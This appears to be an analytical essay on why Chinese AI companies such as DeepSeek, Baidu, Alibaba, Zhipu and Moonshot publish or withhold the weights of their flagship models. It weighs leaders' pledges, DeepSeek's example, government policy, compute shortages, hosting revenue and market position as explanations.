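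Less than four weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Baidu announced that it would open Ernie 4.5 from 30 June 2025. Li told investors that DeepSeek had shown how much opening the best models could help adoption. He had changed his general opinion after about ten months, but Baidu kept its dated promise and published the weights on 30 June. Moonshot also kept a dated promise a year later.

Baidu didn't follow Li's new opinion for long either. In November 2025 it launched Ernie 5.0 as a proprietary model. That is hard to explain if Li still believed that opening the best models wins users. He may have concluded that opening Ernie 4.5 had not won enough users.

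Whether Alibaba's conduct matched its commitment to openness depends on what its leaders meant by "open". At the company's cloud conference in September 2025, Eddie Wu said that Alibaba had firmly chosen open source and wanted Qwen to become the Android of the AI era. Alibaba also launched Qwen3-Max there, its largest model at the time, without releasing its weights. It had also launched Qwen2.5-Max without weights in January.

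Wu's comparison to Android was consistent with Alibaba's later conduct, since Google publishes the core of Android and keeps its most profitable services closed. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max, which the company says rivals the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba did not release its weights. About three weeks later, TechNode reported that Alibaba had opened Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose name indicates 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. An analyst who heard only "open source" would have expected Alibaba to release more than it did, but one who thought about the Android comparison might not have.

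Zhipu changed course without having pledged much. In early 2024 it offered its flagship, GLM-4, only through its own services, although it published smaller models. In July 2025 it released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence, and it has since opened GLM-4.6 and GLM-5. Zhang, speaking to the Global Times and later to Xueqiu, justified what companies had already done but did not say that Zhipu would publish its next model. Tang Jie publicly defended openness in July 2026, while Beijing was considering limits. That took some courage and is better evidence of conviction than Zhang's remarks.

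Zhipu could not have protected its income by keeping GLM-4.5 closed, because a strong free model was already available from DeepSeek. Zhipu earned most of its revenue from installations, which customers can do without Zhipu if the weights are free, and DeepSeek had already damaged that business. ChinaTalk describes a wave of Chinese companies and government bodies that connected DeepSeek's models to their internal systems after R1, and DeepSeek earned nothing from those installations.

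### What predicted openness better than pledges

DeepSeek's release of R1 best explains the timing of its rivals' open releases. Baidu, Moonshot and Zhipu had all kept their previous flagship closed, but each opened one between late June and late July 2025, within about six months of R1. Li openly credited DeepSeek, and Zhipu had a clear commercial reason to respond to it. But DeepSeek's example cannot explain why Baidu later returned to closed models, or why Alibaba, which faced the same competitor, kept its Max models closed throughout. DeepSeek also did not start the practice of releasing open models. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* recounts that many Chinese laboratories at first built on Meta's Llama.

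Government policy changed at nearly the same time, so its effect is difficult to separate from DeepSeek's. Wang, Huang and Zhong, of the state think tank CCID, urged the government to seize the open-source trend that DeepSeek represented, and in July 2026 Xi called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Official encouragement may have made openness safer and more attractive, but all five companies operate under the same government and still make different choices. Alibaba, for example, did not publish Qwen4-Max.

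Policy could matter more from now on. Brand and Lambert report that in October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier models and some other technologies abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology. If the ministry adopted this, publishing weights would become the easiest way for a Chinese company to reach foreign users. The ministry could later remove that option by ending automatic approval.

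Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at Brookings, emphasises the shortage of computing power. Moonshot, for example, suspended new subscriptions after launching K3. Chan told Scientific American that by publishing the weights, a company can "unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in". Other companies then run the model on their own servers, which spreads it further than its maker could alone, and the maker can still sell subscriptions and access.

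Chan's argument fits the differences between the companies quite well. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are short of chips and publish their flagship models. Alibaba has its own cloud business and needs less help to serve its users, so it can keep its best models closed. Chan also expected large platforms such as Databricks to offer K3. Databricks now offers Kimi models. In its terms, it calls them Moonshot's "proprietary models" and forbids customers to use them to build competing models.

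The argument explains the timing less well. Chinese companies have faced American chip controls since 2022, but Moonshot kept Kimi closed until 2025. In early 2024, Yang did not expect chips to be a serious bottleneck, so perhaps the shortage affected his choices only once demand had grown.

A company can also use other companies' hardware without publishing its models. Anthropic's models run on Amazon's servers under a commercial agreement, and outsiders can't download them. The main advantage of open weights is that hundreds of companies can start serving a model without negotiating first. Moonshot gave up part of that advantage when it required most hosts of K3 to sign an agreement. It seems to want other companies' hardware and some control over what they earn with it. Chan's explanation accounts for only part of this.

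Revenue from hosted access may explain companies' licence terms better than it explains their decisions to release weights. DeepSeek lets anyone sell access to its models and, by Liang's account, relies on low prices to protect its own sales. Moonshot, which charges more for K3, requires larger hosts to reach an agreement with it. MiniMax has also tightened its terms. BestHub, a developer site, describes a licence for MiniMax's M2.7 model that allows free use for personal projects, non-profit work and research. It links the change to cheap coding subscriptions that cloud companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Baidu Cloud had built on open models. If this pattern is real, a company that depends on selling access and fears being undercut will tend to restrict hosts before it stops publishing weights.

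Yang himself offered market position as the explanation in 2024, when he said that leaders have little reason to open their models. This has not been properly tested, because none of these companies has led the world. For each open release, Raschka measures how much earlier a public closed model first reached the same score on a combined index. The lag was 130 days for R1, 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot has kept releasing open models as it has moved closer to the lead.

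In 2024, however, Moonshot and Baidu were further behind and kept their models closed. Meta is another awkward case. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that open source was the way forward for AI, but a year later, after Meta had lost ground to its rivals, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. A company that has fallen behind may publish its models to disrupt the market, or keep them closed to avoid helping its competitors.

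A company's decision to open or close its last flagship model predicts its decision on the next one better than most of these explanations do. This rule holds throughout for DeepSeek and for Alibaba's Max models, and since the summer of 2025 for Moonshot and Zhipu. It fails for the three companies that changed course in 2025, and again when Baidu closed Ernie 5.0. It doesn't explain why companies open or close their models, so it is useful for forecasting a release but not for understanding intent.

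### Five companies and five explanations

A small calculation shows how fragile any conclusion is. Of the last flagships discussed here, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu published theirs, while Baidu and Alibaba did not. In the first statements listed for each company, the leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba spoke in favour of openness, and those of Moonshot and Baidu spoke against it or doubted its value. Two of the three companies that published had therefore spoken in favour, against one of the two that did not:

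(2/3) / (1/2) = 1.33

On this count, speaking in favour of openness is very weak evidence that a company will publish its best model, but a different decision by one company could have changed that result. If Alibaba had released Qwen4-Max, three of the four publishers would have spoken in favour, and the only company that withheld its model would have spoken against. The ratio between the share of publishers and the share of withholders that spoke in favour would then be infinite. If Zhipu had instead withheld GLM-5, the ratio would have been (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75, and praise of openness would have been slight evidence against publication.

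The five companies also influence one another, so they are not independent cases, and the three changes of course in 2025 may be closer to one event than to three. By early 2026, open releases had become so common that making one revealed little about a company. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) lists releases from MiniMax, Nanbeige, Alibaba and Ant Group between 12 and 16 February alone.

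Some future decisions would distinguish the explanations better than another year of similar releases. If Moonshot got enough chips to serve all its users and still published its next flagship, the shortage of computing power would look less important. If DeepSeek put a model in L3, sold access to it and withheld the weights, a large price rise afterwards would make a commercial motive more likely, since Liang has said that open weights do not suit a company that wants very high profits. Unchanged prices would fit the safety explanation better.
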